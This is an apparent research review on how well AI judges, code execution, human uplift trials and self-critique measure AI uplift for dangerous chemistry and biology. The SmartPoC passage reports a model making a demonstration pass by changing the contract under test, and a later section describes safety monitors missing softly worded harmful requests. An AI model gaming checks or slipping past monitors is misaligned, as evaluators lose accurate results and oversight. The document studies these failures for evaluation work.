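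Human experts reviewed 200 answers and found 90 of them malicious. The HarmBench classifier, a popular judge at the time, flagged 110, of which 40 were false alarms, and missed 20 of the malicious ones.

Mei and colleagues then added checks to the classifier. Their system tests whether a flagged answer is coherent, runs any code it contains, and compares its claims about chemistry and biology with reference knowledge from experts. It raised only 11 false alarms and missed 22 malicious answers. The later checks can only clear answers that the first stage has flagged, so they reduce false alarms but can't catch malicious answers that the first stage missed.

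The 40 false alarms overstate how much expertise the classifier lacked, because a judge can recognize gibberish without knowing chemistry. The sample also came from older, weaker models, and half of it came from a dataset that Mei and colleagues had built to expose this problem. Useless answers are probably much less common now.

Errors in newer models' answers are harder to see than those in Mei and colleagues' incoherent answers, which were easy to dismiss. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of routine genetic engineering, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced a successful protocol in 27% of attempts, the best result of any system. The failed attempts often contained a lot of correct work and a few decisions that ruined it. A judge that scores the proportion of correct detail would rate many of these failures highly.

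Some judges are instructed to check correctness but probably lack the knowledge to do it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a judge built on Gemma 2B, a very small model. The judge's instructions reserve the top score for "specific, detailed, and correct information", but on specialized procedures it probably gives that score to any specific, detailed answer that sounds correct.

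A wrong answer isn't always harmless, either. Wrong instructions for something dangerous could injure the person following them, or the neighbors. Some readers could also correct the mistake. A chemist who read the ethanol handout would know to put water in the flask. A test of correctness can't determine whether a mistake makes an answer harmless, because that depends on who reads it.

### Running code instead of judging it

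In computer security, an evaluator can often test a claim in a model's output by running code instead of asking for someone's opinion. To test a claim that a certain input crashes a program, the evaluator can try the input on a disposable copy of the program, cut off from other computers. If the program crashes, the claim is true, even if nobody understands why it crashed.

Running code also gives a good measure of how well models judge it by reading. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), older models given a plain prompt and no test cases recognized whether code met its specification only 52% to 78% of the time. GPT-4o's score on one benchmark rose from 52% to 85% when the prompt had it compare the code's behavior with the specification, so the plain prompt had evidently not drawn out all of its ability.

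*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) used 1,560 programs that passed a demanding set of tests and 904 that failed. Models that judged the programs by reading them had F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.90. If F1 counts correct programs as the positives, approving every program would score about 0.78, so the weakest judges did no better than that.

Current models catch nearly all bugs in some tests, but they also reject good code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a study by Mahmud in which 12 current models reviewed matched pairs of hardware designs, one confirmed by simulation to be correct and the other buggy. All but one overlooked at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. A harm judge that often rejected correct code would let through a lot of working malicious code because it wrongly believed the code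 was broken.

Lin and colleagues found the opposite with exam questions, where judges accepted too many wrong answers. The models here are newer, and a reviewer whose job is to find bugs may look for reasons to reject.

### Reading the result of a run

Even when the code is run, someone or something has to decide what the result means. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), AI agents had to trigger particular security flaws in real software. One automatic rule counted an attempt as a success only if the original program crashed and the repaired version ran cleanly. In one set of attempts with 106 true successes, the rule found 50 and wrongly counted two failures as successes. A language model that read the evidence from the same runs found 99 and wrongly counted three.

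Across all the attempts, 99.1% of the successes the judge reported were real, and it found 97.2% of the real ones. That is far better than any judge did at finding mistakes in chemistry or biology by reading alone. Reading a crash report takes less knowledge than predicting a crash from the code. The figures may slightly overstate the judge's accuracy, because the manual review that corrected its verdicts also produced the final labels, so any mistake the reviewers missed would count as correct.

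*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) divides the work in a similar way. An automatic check replays each reported crash on fresh virtual machines, which are simulated computers, and rejects the report if the crash doesn't happen again. A language model then reads the evidence and decides whether the report is valid, whether it duplicates another, and how serious the flaw is.

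A run can also succeed for the wrong reason. *SmartPoC* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes code to demonstrate flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that handle money on a blockchain. The system then runs that code. Experts agreed with about 98% of the flaws it confirmed. But *SmartPoC* warns that a model can make a demonstration pass by changing the contract under test instead of exposing the original flaw. Checks before each run catch some of these cases, though subtle ones may get through.

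Tests can be too strict as well. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, the models also wrote their own tests, which caught 94% to 99.8% of the wrong programs but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones. If an evaluator used such tests to measure a dangerous coding skill, most of the model's real successes would count as failures. Human-made benchmarks have the same weakness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a set of programming tasks, reports 39 faulty tasks that the first audit had missed, because some faults appeared only when a capable AI agent wrote a reasonable solution and the tests rejected it.

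### What running the code leaves open

Suppose a model writes a short file that crashes an old version of a free calculator app. Running the file proves that the flaw is real. It doesn't show whether somebody published the same flaw years ago, in which case the model has added nothing. It also doesn't show whether anyone still uses that version, or whether an attacker could use the crash to do more than annoy a user.

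A judge with a search engine could often find out whether a flaw is already public. The value of a crash to an attacker is harder to assess, because it depends on what else the attacker can do and which computers they want to reach. The Windows benchmark's judge uses a fixed rubric to sort flaws into four classes of impact, but a successful replay of the crash can't confirm that the judge chose the right class.

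An evaluator who counted only working code would miss broken code that may still be useful, since a programmer can fix a missing bracket in seconds. Mei and colleagues' system therefore compares broken code with examples that experts have checked, to see whether the code would still help an attacker.

Evaluators can't test a chemistry or biology procedure as easily as they can run code. Carrying out a dangerous procedure to see whether it works would be reckless and usually illegal, so they have to test their judges on harmless procedures and hope that the results carry over. Automated laboratories don't solve this problem because, as Li and colleagues point out, the code controlling the equipment can be valid while the experiment is scientifically wrong. For example, a robot would heat benzoic acid in ethanol, cool it and filter it without reporting an error, but somebody would still have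 to check whether crystals had formed.

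## Human trials: whether graded text predicts real uplift

An expert who calls a procedure correct is predicting that it would work. To judge uplift, the expert must also predict whether a certain kind of person could carry out the procedure with a model's help but not without it. To check that second prediction, researchers have to give people a task and see how they do.

### How an uplift trial works

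Researchers divide people into two groups, ideally at random. One group can use language models and the internet, and the control group can use only the internet. Both groups attempt the same tasks, and the difference in their results is the uplift. The researchers have to block the control group's access to AI, including the summaries that now appear in search results. They often remove the models' safeguards to learn how much a model could help someone who had bypassed them.

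Human trials can score participants using an answer key, expert review of their written plans, or a physical test of what they made. The first two methods assess only text, as a harm judge does. The result of a physical test also depends on whether participants understood the instructions, noticed the mistakes in them and had the skill to follow them.

### Novices answering questions on a computer

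In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices eight sets of difficult problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, did the longer coding and design tasks, each person working either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

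Accuracy rose from about 5% in the control group to just over 17% among novices with models, or roughly three and a half times. The researchers report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds.

Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On a virology test, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without them, while experts scored 22%. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use models.

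Even on computer-based tests, novices using models didn't always do as well as the models alone. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, while novices with access to models scored 25%. Grading only the models' own answers would have overestimated what these novices could do with them. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, on which novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. But a few participants found questions from that exam online, which may have helped.

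Models gave no measurable uplift on one virology design task, where the control group scored 58% and the group with models scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. Refusals by some models and a missing section in the participants' instructions also make the result less reliable. If their explanation is right, though, the same model answer could help someone without the paper a lot and someone who has it very little, and an expert grading the answer would give it the same score in both cases.

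### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the largest randomized trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They assigned 77 to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

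Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. Three formed the core sequence: keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that doctors use in gene therapy. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and everyone had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff who didn't know which group had produced each sample scored the results by measuring the samples with laboratory instruments.

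Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data fit anything from a large drop in success to more than a doubling.

Other measures favored the group with models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). People with models also succeeded about six days sooner. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, but this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people who pass an early step are more likely to reach the later ones.

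Hong and colleagues then pooled the five tasks in a statistical model they chose after seeing the results. It estimated that AI models would multiply success on a typical task of this type by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The AI models probably helped novices a little, and the trial seems to rule out a very large effect.

### Why the two trials differ

Both trials used models from the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so model generation doesn't explain the gap between the trials.

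Low statistical power partly explains why Hong and colleagues found a smaller effect than Zhang and colleagues. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Still, the trial would probably have detected an effect as large as the one Zhang and colleagues found. If models had multiplied the control group's odds by 4.16, about 17 of the 77 people with models would have completed the core sequence. Four did, and the top of the confidence interval corresponds to only about 13.

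Hands-on skill is the most popular explanation. Biologists call much of it tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that is hard to put into words. A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), assumes that a lack of skill often stops untrained people more than a lack of knowledge does. The 12 scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) said that AI couldn't match human tacit knowledge and that their experiments were too important to risk an AI error. Both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

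This explanation has limits. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people often confuse manual technique with expert judgment. They estimate that a novice can learn techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing a new kind of failure takes years of experience. The cell culture result supports them. Hong and colleagues expected the task to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the control group succeeded without a teacher.

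Some of the failures came from bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with models and their laboratory notebooks. They looked closely at the DNA assembly task, which required choosing the right pieces of DNA before doing any work by hand. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many had requested both right and wrong pieces, and then used the wrong ones.

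According to the notebooks, only 29 people had both the right pieces and a suitable method in their final attempt, and 12 of them succeeded. That puts the success rate for the hands-on part at about 41%, not the 21% that the earlier count implied. If all 60 had chosen workable pieces and methods and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task. This estimate is probably too high, since people who chose well may also have been better in the lab, but it suggests that correct advice could have made a big difference.

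The models often recommended the wrong pieces, and many participants couldn't tell. An expert could have checked the recommendations against the DNA sequences. A harm judge that assessed only how specific and confident the advice was would have overrated it. Zhang and colleagues found that participants also had trouble recognizing wrong answers on computer tasks, where those with models averaged only about 45% accuracy on answers they were completely sure of.

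The two kinds of scoring also measure different things. In a test with an answer key, an expert has already worded the questions precisely, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to work out what to ask. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled poorly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do. A laboratory sequence also requires every stage to succeed. Most participants with models succeeded at the cell culture, but the main result counted only those who also assembled the DNA and produced the virus.

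### Plans that experts score

AI developers mostly use a cheaper design, in which participants write a plan and experts grade it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an early example from Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The institute listed no comparable trial from the six other developers it reviewed.

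In evaluating Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic asked biologists with doctoral-level training but no background in biological weapons to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. They had 16 hours. The rubric had 96 points and 18 "critical-failure gates", each a mistake that would make the whole procedure fail. Counting these mistakes separately keeps a high average score from hiding them.

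The protocols written by the 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 people who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than those of the 6 people who had only the internet. No participant produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures.

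These results are good evidence that the model improved written plans, but they don't show how many people could have carried out a plan without critical failures. Anthropic acknowledges that a perfect score would still leave a large gap between writing a protocol and carrying it out, because the laboratory work is difficult even for experts.

Plans can also make a model look like a substitute for expertise. In June 2026, Anthropic described an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, designed a defense against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a plant disease specialist on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic suggests that access to its model, Claude Mythos 5, canceled out the specialists' advantage. But with six teams, general biologists would take the top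 two places one time in five by chance. The exercise also didn't test the plans by growing plants.

The number of expert graders can be small too. MCNAIR reviewed the evidence on a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and noted that the evaluations involving people may have relied on fewer than ten experts. Only three gave feedback on how much the model could help with chemical weapons.

### What an expert reader doesn't know

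Domain experts can be poor at predicting what untrained people will achieve. Before the results of the laboratory trial were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how many novices would complete the core sequence (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table gives the median forecasts for two of the groups.

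| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, and the biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The samples were small and the differences between groups weren't statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that virologists are worse than other forecasters. It is better evidence that knowing virology doesn't make someone good at predicting how novices will do.

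The virologists' largest error was in forecasting how many people would succeed with the internet alone. They expected more than four times as many as actually did. Their median forecasts with and without models imply that models would multiply success by about 1.3, close to the 1.42 that Hong and colleagues later estimated, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The virologists may have judged reasonably well how much a model's advice would help but underestimated how hard the work is for a beginner. Experts who learned these techniques long ago may have forgotten which parts were difficult.

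Expert labels are therefore a better standard for harm judges on some questions than on others. A chemist can confirm that benzoic acid should crystallize from water and not from ethanol, but wouldn't know from their training in chemistry how many first-time students would lose the crystals down the sink. A developer couldn't learn that number from a judge either, even if the judge matched the chemist's verdict on every text.

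Experts reading a plan can predict failure more reliably than success. A plan with a fatal error that its user won't notice will fail however skilled the user is, while the success of a plan without errors still depends on the user. A low grade from a competent expert who has looked for other routes to the same result is therefore strong evidence against uplift for novices, but a high grade shows only that the text is no longer the obstacle.

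Developers could use trials to learn how grades relate to outcomes. In a personal post published by the research organization METR (2026), a co-author of the laboratory trial proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the cheaper tests that developers run on every model. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four leading models while it ran. Developers can't repeat a trial for each release, but its results could show, for example, what share of novices succeed with advice that experts rate as fully correct.

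### Skilled users may gain more

A trial of novices may understate how much models can help more dangerous people. Someone with laboratory training can ask better questions, notice wrong answers and put good ones into practice. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 gave more capable scientific help to users with more expertise, although non-experts also benefited.

The same improvement in a model's text can help some users much more than others. Suppose an old model gets a procedure right 60% of the time and a new one gets it right 90% of the time. If novices can carry out 10% of the correct procedures they receive, and trained chemists can carry out 80%, the new model raises the novices' success rate from 6% to 9% and the chemists' from 48% to 72%. Both rates rise by half, but the chemists gain 24 percentage points and the novices gain 3. To have an 80% chance of detecting these gains,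 a trial would need roughly 1,200 participants per arm if it tested novices, but only about 60 per arm if it tested chemists.

The example assumes that nobody corrects a wrong procedure. Real chemists would correct some, so they would depend less on the model being right. They could also do many tasks without it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that specialists mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, while experts from neighboring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The largest danger may therefore come from people who have good laboratory skills but lack knowledge of one field.

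Those people may also overrate the help they get. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic concluded that it helped most in areas the user knew least about. One cautioned that this impression might partly reflect how hard it is to recognize errors outside one's own field. Users' ratings of a model's helpfulness are therefore a poor substitute for measuring what they achieve.

The co-author who wrote the METR post also wants researchers to start piloting trials with skilled participants now. Such trials would be harder to organize, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is harder to define than success at an established protocol. The 2025 result is also a weak guide to current risk, even for novices, because models have since changed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled participants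 in the DNA task, and expect future trials to find more uplift.

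## Self-critique in training, where the judge is the author

Most of the judges described so far graded text written by another model, and researchers could check a sample of their verdicts. In training, a model may judge its own drafts hundreds of thousands of times, and nobody reads most of the verdicts. If the model doesn't know that a detail is dangerous or wrong, that gap in its knowledge affects both the draft and the verdict.

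### The steps of constitutional self-critique

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, introduced the best-known version of this procedure at Anthropic. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. Instead, they wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and had models apply them:

1. A model trained only to be helpful drafts an answer to a prompt designed to draw out something harmful.
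2. The model critiques its draft against a random principle, for example by identifying ways in which the draft is dangerous, unethical or illegal.
3. The model revises the draft to remove those problems. It goes through four rounds of critique and revision.
4. The researchers train a fresh model on the revised answers, together with helpful answers to ordinary requests.
5. The newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model, the feedback model, chooses the less harmful one according to a random principle.
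6. A preference model learns to predict those choices, along with people's choices of the more helpful answer. Its scores then serve as the reward in further training of the assistant.

The feedback model made 182,831 choices about harm, one for each harmful prompt. People made none of them.

The model judges harm when it critiques a draft, and the feedback model judges harm when it chooses between two answers. If the critique overlooks a hazardous detail, the revision may drop the draft's alarming wording but keep working instructions, and the next model learns from it as an example of a good answer. If the feedback model picks the more dangerous answer, the preference model learns to score similar answers highly, and further training makes them more common.

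A confident mistake does more damage than an unsure one, because the preference model learns from the probability the feedback model gives each option. Suppose again that benzoic acid crystals were dangerous. A feedback model that couldn't tell the water recipe from the ethanol one would give each about 50%, and the assistant would learn almost nothing about solvents from the comparison. When the feedback model reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%. Bai and colleagues restricted them to 40–60%, because the assistant otherwise learned to give more extreme responses. This limit also reduces the influence of any mistaken label.

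Some developers now separate the model that learns the principles from the final assistant. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training one copy of a pretrained model on data about the principles it should follow, training another by large-scale reinforcement learning, and then combining what the two learned into a single model. Because both copies started from the same pretrained model, the one trained on the principles probably has most of the same knowledge gaps as the other.

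Developers also remove some material before training begins. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) says that most leading labs do at least basic filtering of this kind. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) noted that none of the developers who had mentioned filtering for harmful content gave precise details of what they removed or how they tested the result.

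### How far the training signal inherits the judge's limits

In Bai and colleagues' main example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the draft recommends an app that doesn't exist. The critique describes hacking as an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal, but doesn't mention that the advice is useless. This verdict would be a false alarm as a measurement of uplift, but it leads to the right revision, which advises against hacking. A model can learn to decline a whole category of requests from a judge that recognizes only the topic.

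That may be why poor critiques did so little damage. Bai and colleagues found that their largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its drafts. For large models, asking directly for a revision without a critique worked about as well. But crowdworkers judged harmlessness, and they probably wouldn't have noticed if a revision had kept a hazardous detail from specialized chemistry.

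The judge's knowledge matters more when the developer wants the assistant to withhold specific details rather than refuse outright. Suppose the assistant should explain a reaction to chemistry students but leave out the one step that makes the product dangerous. A judge that doesn't know which step that is can't enforce the rule, even after reading many drafts.

Even so, a trained model doesn't simply copy its judge's mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained larger models on labels from smaller ones already tuned for the task. On average over 15 language tasks, the larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, passing their supervisors' 79.2%. When the smaller model was wrong but the larger one would have been right if trained on correct labels, the larger one trained on the smaller one's labels was still right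 71.9% of the time.

This result gives only limited reassurance about self-critique. The students could correct their supervisors because they knew things their supervisors didn't. They gained less when their mistakes were more like their supervisors' (correlation −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy). A model that judges itself is an extreme case of this similarity, so training can average out its random mistakes but not its consistent ones.

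### Three sources of a dangerous detail

The judge's ignorance matters in different ways depending on how the detail got into the draft.

The model may have learned the detail and be able to check it. If asked separately which solvent to use for benzoic acid, it would answer water and could explain why. Self-critique could then catch a mistake, although the model may not use that knowledge. Sun and colleagues found that judges often misjudged problems they could solve.

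The model may also write a correct detail that it can't verify. Language models choose their words partly at random, so they sometimes give an answer they wouldn't endorse. Suppose a recipe works only with water, and a model writes "water" in 30% of its drafts and "ethanol" in the rest, but always prefers ethanol when judging. If it flags only recipes that it thinks would work, it will pass every working draft and flag every failed one, whereas a judge that flagged any draft on the topic would flag them all.

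The detail may also come from a document, a search tool or the user. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract, even though they lacked the knowledge. A model can therefore repeat or summarize a hazardous procedure that it could not have written from memory.

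O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model with a search tool may offer little uplift in such cases, because the user could have searched without it. That objection is good when the model only finds a page, but weaker when the model explains a paper the user couldn't understand or fills a gap in one document with a detail from another.

### When ignorance protects

A model that lacks the knowledge to recognize a hazard usually can't produce it either. If that is right, self-critique doesn't need an outside expert, because the judge's knowledge grows along with the author's.

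The best support comes from Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*. They trained eight open models on sentences stating 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models consistently learned to recognize the right answer before they could produce it. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers declined faster than their ability to recognize them.

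Leading models show a similar gap on real facts. GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013. When Davidson and colleagues proposed scores instead, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, about 87% of the scores it approved would be right. The real figure would probably be lower, because a model is likely to find its own mistakes plausible.

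These were single facts, and a procedure combines many. Davidson and colleagues also found that recognition can lag behind production when a fact changes. After they retrained models on a new answer, the models stopped producing the old one but still accepted both as correct. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites other work questioning whether models are generally better at judging their own answers than at producing good ones.

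The argument from ignorance clearly fails when the detail comes from outside the model, and it also fails when the user can ask many times and test the results. If a model gets a procedure right in 5% of independent attempts, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 drafts works. A novice wouldn't know which one, but a trained chemist might be able to find out. This is another reason to expect skilled users to gain more from a model's help.

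The argument also assumes that the knowledge needed to carry out a procedure is the same as the knowledge needed to see its danger. A model could know exactly how to purify a compound but not what someone could use it for, and so wrongly judge the text harmless.

Reusing old verdicts creates a further problem. If a developer trains next year's model on preference labels from this year's model, the new author could have much more knowledge than the old judge had. The argument is strongest when a single model works from memory, judges its current drafts and serves a user who can't tell a good draft from a bad one.

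### Self-correction without outside feedback

Even when a model has the relevant knowledge, asking it to check its work doesn't reliably help. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer questions, review their answers and then answer again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
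|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, grade-school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Earlier studies had reported large gains, but their procedures used the true answer to stop the review as soon as the model was right. With this help, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the common-sense test, which has five options per question. Most of the gain came from stopping at the right answer, since a model that guessed at random among the options it hadn't yet tried would have reached about 88% after two reviews.

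Self-review is also riskier for a good model because it has more correct answers to spoil. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 answers right. If it then fixes three of its five mistakes but spoils four correct answers, its score falls to 94. A self-critic that correctly fixes or leaves alone most answers can still lower the score if most of the answers it reviews were already right.

These results are compatible with Bai and colleagues' success because the tasks were different. Huang and colleagues asked models to find mistakes in their own reasoning. Bai and colleagues started with a model trained only to be helpful, then instructed it to remove harmful content. That instruction specified what the developers wanted, and the model could follow it without learning any new chemistry.

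Huang and colleagues found a similar effect in a test that asked models to write text containing certain concepts. An earlier study had improved the results through self-correction, but its feedback prompts stated the requirements more fully than its original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

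The type of check therefore matters. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that self-correction works differently across tasks, and gives explicit constraints as an example of what models can check. Checking whether a text gives instructions for making a weapon is fairly close to checking an explicit constraint, but checking whether those instructions would work is not.

It isn't clear whether more capable models correct themselves better. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, reports that GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8% of its mistakes on a set of mathematics problems, while a much more accurate DeepSeek model fixed only 16.7%. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. But the accuracy figures imply that DeepSeek made only about 30 mistakes and fixed about five, so the difference in rates could easily be due to chance.

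Studies also disagree about what limits models' ability to correct themselves. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) cites research suggesting that models can repair an error once they know where it is but have trouble finding it. In Li's experiments, hints about the location of errors made all three models worse at correcting them.

Some of this weakness probably comes from how developers train models, and they may be able to fix it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* describes work by Tsui, who found that models corrected their own errors less readily than errors from elsewhere. Adding the word "Wait" recovered some of the ability, and Tsui traced the gap to a shortage of corrections in the training examples. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training models to check their work makes them more reliable. Neither remedy gives a model knowledge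 it lacks, such as which solvent to use.

### A different model with the same mistakes

Using a different model as the judge helps only if the two models make different mistakes. A judge that shares the author's errors is worse at telling good outputs from bad ones than its own competence suggests.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so part of this overlap would occur between any two test-takers. But more accurate models shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for whether the same company had made both models.

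Goel and colleagues showed how this affects judges by having nine models grade free-text answers from 39 models without reference answers. Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen 2.5 7B, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

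Newer models still make correlated errors. Davidson and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on historical stock market prices, and both were more than 90% accurate. They still failed on the same items over twice as often as chance would predict, perhaps because some dates are harder for every model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge, and switching to each company's higher-tier model didn't remove them. The study could not show whether shared training or unstated conventions among the human raters caused the correlation.

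Safety monitors have a related weakness. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that every monitor tested was worst at catching the harmful requests that the target model would answer. Soft wording was an important cause, and training one monitor on softer versions of the same requests raised the share it caught from 24% to 98%. The monitor needed better examples rather than more expertise. A gap in a judge's knowledge of virology would be harder to fix this way, because someone would have to know the right verdicts.

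A developer who uses a second company's model as the feedback model should therefore expect some benefit, but not an independent opinion. Having experts review a sample of the drafts on which both models agree would be a better check.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

A developer can try to keep a model from helping with a weapon by removing the relevant science from its training text. This leaves the model with less knowledge that could be misused, but also with less knowledge for judging harm.

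Research on toxic language shows that this trade-off can occur. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering toxic text out of the training data made a model less likely to write such text but worse at identifying it. Removing the least toxic documents instead produced the models that were best at identifying toxicity. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant and added posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive content. Their models became steadily better at detecting toxicity as the share of 4chan posts rose from 0% to 25%.

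These results may not carry over to technical hazards. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see examples of a bad tendency, such as insulting people, to learn to avoid it. Scientific facts are more precise and come from a small part of the training data, so removing them may be safer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that filtering out a broad domain of knowledge seems to limit harmful capabilities better than targeting a narrow behavior. This explains why filtering prevents a model from producing technical help, but a judge may still need the missing facts.

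Rathi and Radford came closest to testing this. They removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, and one wrote that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. The classifiers could distinguish medical from nonmedical words almost as well for the filtered models as for an unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But they did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models had mostly learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones.

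After a little refusal training, models whose training data had individual medical words removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing other requests notably more often. Removing whole documents worked badly, because those models refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

A filtered model might therefore be able to judge whether a topic is dangerous but not whether a text on that topic is correct. It could flag both the water and ethanol handouts because benzoic acid was unfamiliar, without being able to tell which one would produce crystals. It might also flag harmless chemistry that was equally unfamiliar.

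How the knowledge is removed probably matters too. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text. Their filtered models could answer biology questions when given the relevant abstract, but the models with circuit breaking often still failed. A filtered judge could therefore probably compare an answer with an expert's reference, while a judge with circuit breaking might not be able to use the reference.

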